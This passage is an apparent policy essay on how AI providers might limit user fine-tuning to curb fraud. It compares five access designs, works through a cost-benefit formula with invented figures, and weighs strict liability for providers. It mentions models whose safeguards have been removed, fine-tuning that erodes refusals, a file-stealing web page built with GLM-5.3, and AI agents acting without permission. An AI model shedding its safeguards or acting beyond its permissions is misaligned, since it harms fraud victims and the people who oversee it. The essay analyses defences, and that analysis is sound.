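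Switching to an open model takes skill and money. A model as large as GLM-5.3 needs far more expensive hardware than a personal computer, and someone has to keep it running. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as comparable US models. A fraudster can also download a smaller model with its safeguards already removed (Hugging Face lists thousands) or pay a criminal reseller to run one.

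People who fine-tune are probably better able than ordinary users to switch to an open-weight model, because they already know how to prepare a training file and much the same file will work there. A limit on hosted training would therefore mostly stop people who want a customised model but can't or won't set one up elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how many of them there are.

Wider access to a capable model also doesn't immediately cause a matching rise in harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) had argued that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. By October 30, after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities, he still largely held that view but was nervous about it. He points out that an attack has several stages. The research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files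 from people who visited it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

### Five ways to offer training

Providers can limit fine-tuning without closing their services. The table compares how well five designs protect against fraud. "Reversal" means how easily the provider can undo a harmful fine-tuning job after discovering it.

| Design | Harm prevented | Cost to honest users | Evasion | Reversal |
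|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user training | All misuse of fine-tuning at that provider, but no misuse of instructions | High for those who can't manage with prompts | Easy for anyone who can use an open-weight model | No new jobs to reverse |
| Approved and identified customers only | Probably most casual misuse | Delay and paperwork, worst for new and small firms | Needs a stolen account or a convincing front company | Easy, and the provider knows whom to report |
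| Provider-run training with constraints | Broad loss of refusals, but perhaps not a narrow skill at fraud | Low for common tasks, high for some unusual ones | Unknown for customers who adapt to the constraints | Easy |
| Training of weaker models only | Little, because fraud rarely needs the best model | Worse results on difficult tasks | Often unnecessary | Easy |
| Open access with monitoring | Whatever fraud would have followed detection | Low, apart from lost privacy and false alarms | Depends on how ordinary the requests look | Easy for the model, impossible for harm already done |

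Refusing all user training is the simplest limit to enforce. It also frees the provider from screening files and investigating customers, which may make it attractive even where abuse is rare. Its main weakness is that it would not have affected the Poipet network. The provider also can no longer monitor anyone who moves their training to their own computer, so it can't warn banks about them or preserve records for the police.

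Access to some powerful models already requires approval. Baptista and Chen reported that Anthropic gives Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards of its public counterpart, only to vetted organisations. According to 龙, the Trump administration has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages and approve customers one at a time during the first stage. Z.ai objects to this kind of restriction, arguing that small teams need access too.

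Approval works well for the phishing-drill firm, which can show its contract with the bank before uploading any emails. It works much less well for a new company or a volunteer language project, because neither has a track record. A provider could let such customers run small jobs under close monitoring and ask for more evidence only when they want a stronger model or a larger job. It should also expect some criminals to get past the identity check by using accounts stolen from honest customers.

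A provider can avoid judging customers by constraining the training itself for everyone. It can add safety examples, penalise large changes to the model or limit the length of training. These constraints protect well against accidental safety loss, which is likely to be more common than deliberate abuse. They are much less certain to stop a gang, because a gang would need only a narrow harmful skill, and some constraints leave such a skill intact.

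Restricting fine-tuning to weaker models makes more sense for preventing hacking than for preventing fraud. A provider could let customers fine-tune any closed model no more capable than the best open-weight one, on the theory that a criminal would gain little from the hosted version. At the current lag between closed and open-weight models, a new closed model would become trainable after about half a year. The restriction would keep hackers from fine-tuning a closed model while it is furthest ahead of open-weight ones. A fraud gang could use an older model instead, so the restriction would mainly hold back customers with difficult legitimate tasks.

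Saxe recommends making closed models widely available, looking for abuse and responding quickly, which is closest to open access with monitoring. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and gain more from good tools. This argument is stronger in cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw. A bank customer who receives a fake email gets no comparable benefit from the sender's ability to fine-tune.

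The designs work better together. Monitoring finds misuse that approval let through, and identifying customers makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban. Constraints protect honest customers however the provider admits them. A provider that combines all three should still check whether each one catches anything the others miss, because each delays some honest users.

### A simple test

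A limit is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs honest users. The harm it prevents in a year is

harm prevented = H × b × (1 − m)

H is the harm from misuse of the hosted service, b is the share of that harm the limit blocks, and m is the share of blocked harm that continues elsewhere. The provider compares the net harm prevented with V, the value that honest users lose.

The share m should measure harm rather than people. If 80% of the blocked fraudsters switch to an open-weight model and each does three quarters as much damage as before, m is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. If the open-weight model is as good for scams and harder to monitor, each could do more damage than before.

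V needs the same care. A company that loses hosted training at one provider but gets an equally good model elsewhere loses only the cost of moving. Easy switching therefore reduces both sides of the comparison, because fraudsters can turn to the same services and open-weight models as honest customers.

Suppose misuse of a hosted fine-tuning service causes $10 million of harm a year (H). That figure and the values for b and V below are invented, though b and V follow the comparison of the designs. The last three columns give the net benefit, H × b × (1 − m) − V, in millions of dollars.

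| Design | Share blocked (b) | Value lost (V) | Net benefit if 20% moves | If 50% moves | If 90% moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user training | 100% | $4.0m | +4.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Approved customers only | 70% | $1.0m | +4.6 | +2.5 | −0.3 |
| Training with constraints | 30% | $0.5m | +1.9 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Weaker models only | 20% | $2.0m | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Open access with monitoring | 50% | $0.3m | +3.7 | +2.2 | +0.2 |

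In this example, displacement decides the result. If 20% of the blocked harm moves elsewhere, four of the five designs are worthwhile and approval is the best. If 90% moves, only monitoring remains worthwhile, and only just. The point at which a design stops being worthwhile is

m = 1 − V / (H × b)

This gives 60% for a complete ban, 86% for approval and 94% for monitoring. An expensive limit is worthwhile only if most offenders give up, but a cheap one can be worthwhile even if most of them move elsewhere.

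Displacement matters only if there is enough hosted misuse. If H were $2 million instead of $10 million, a complete ban would cost honest users $4 million to prevent at most $2 million of harm, so it would not be worthwhile even if nobody moved elsewhere. Approval would be worthwhile only if less than 29% of the blocked harm moved, and monitoring only if less than 70% did.

With no documented fraud involving a legitimate provider's fine-tuning service, H could be very small, or large and hidden. A provider can narrow the range by auditing a random sample of past jobs and checking how customers used the models. Displacement is harder to study because it happens outside the provider's service. A provider could estimate it by tightening access in stages and asking banks whether the scams linked to blocked accounts stopped, shrank or continued with new messages.

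On present evidence, a large share of fraudsters blocked from fine-tuning would probably move to another model, which favours light limits over a complete ban. A ban would be easier to justify for a dangerous skill that only the newest closed models have, because offenders who moved would lose much more.

The test doesn't account for who bears the loss. A pensioner's lost savings may matter more than an inconvenience to a software company worth the same in dollars. A provider could count victims' losses at two or three times their amount, which would make every limit look better. But this would have the same effect as raising H, so a limit that nearly all offenders can escape would still fail the test.

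### Making providers pay for misuse

A provider deciding for itself how much to limit fine-tuning may leave out some of the harm from fraud, because victims bear most of it. Making the provider liable would give it a financial reason to count their losses. The most discussed version of this idea is strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if it was not careless and did not intend it. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares it with the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

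Kahn links the growing support to incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, and to the companies' own warnings about cyberattacks. User fine-tuning is a harder case because a third person deliberately causes the harm. A legislature would have to decide whether the provider pays the whole loss, shares it with the customer, or pays only when the customer has disappeared.

Making providers liable for harm from fine-tuning might limit access by raising prices. As a rough example, suppose that 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful and that each causes $100,000 in losses. A provider liable for all these losses would owe $1 million, or $100 per job. Training cost an average of $120 per job in the experiments by Egler and colleagues, so passing on the liability would nearly double the price. If an audit stopped 56% of the harmful jobs, the liability would fall to $44 per job. The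 audit would save the provider money if it cost less than $56 per job.

On these invented figures, strict liability would probably encourage better checks without necessarily ending user training. But if each harmful job caused $1 million in losses, liability would average $1,000 per job, and many providers would probably stop offering the service. Those that continued might refuse any customer who looked even slightly risky. The phishing-drill firm could lose access even with a good contract, because the provider would earn only a small fee for accepting the firm and could owe a very large sum if it had misjudged the firm.

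A negligence rule would be more lenient, because the provider would pay damages only if it had failed to take reasonable care. It could keep serving unusual customers as long as it ran the expected checks. But courts would have to decide what those checks are, and providers don't publish the detection and false positive rates that would help courts decide. A law could instead shield any provider that passed an independent audit from liability, though providers might then do just enough to pass.

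Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last effect is plausible because a company liable for its customers' conduct may prefer to build the final product itself and control how people use it. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, so they could limit their liability only by releasing weaker models or none at all.

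If the rule covered only hosted services, it would raise their prices and make unmonitored open-weight models more attractive to both honest and dishonest users. If it also covered open-weight developers, a victim in Ohio might have to collect damages from a company in Beijing. In either case, the victim would first have to show which model wrote the fake bank email, and it usually isn't possible to tell from the email alone.
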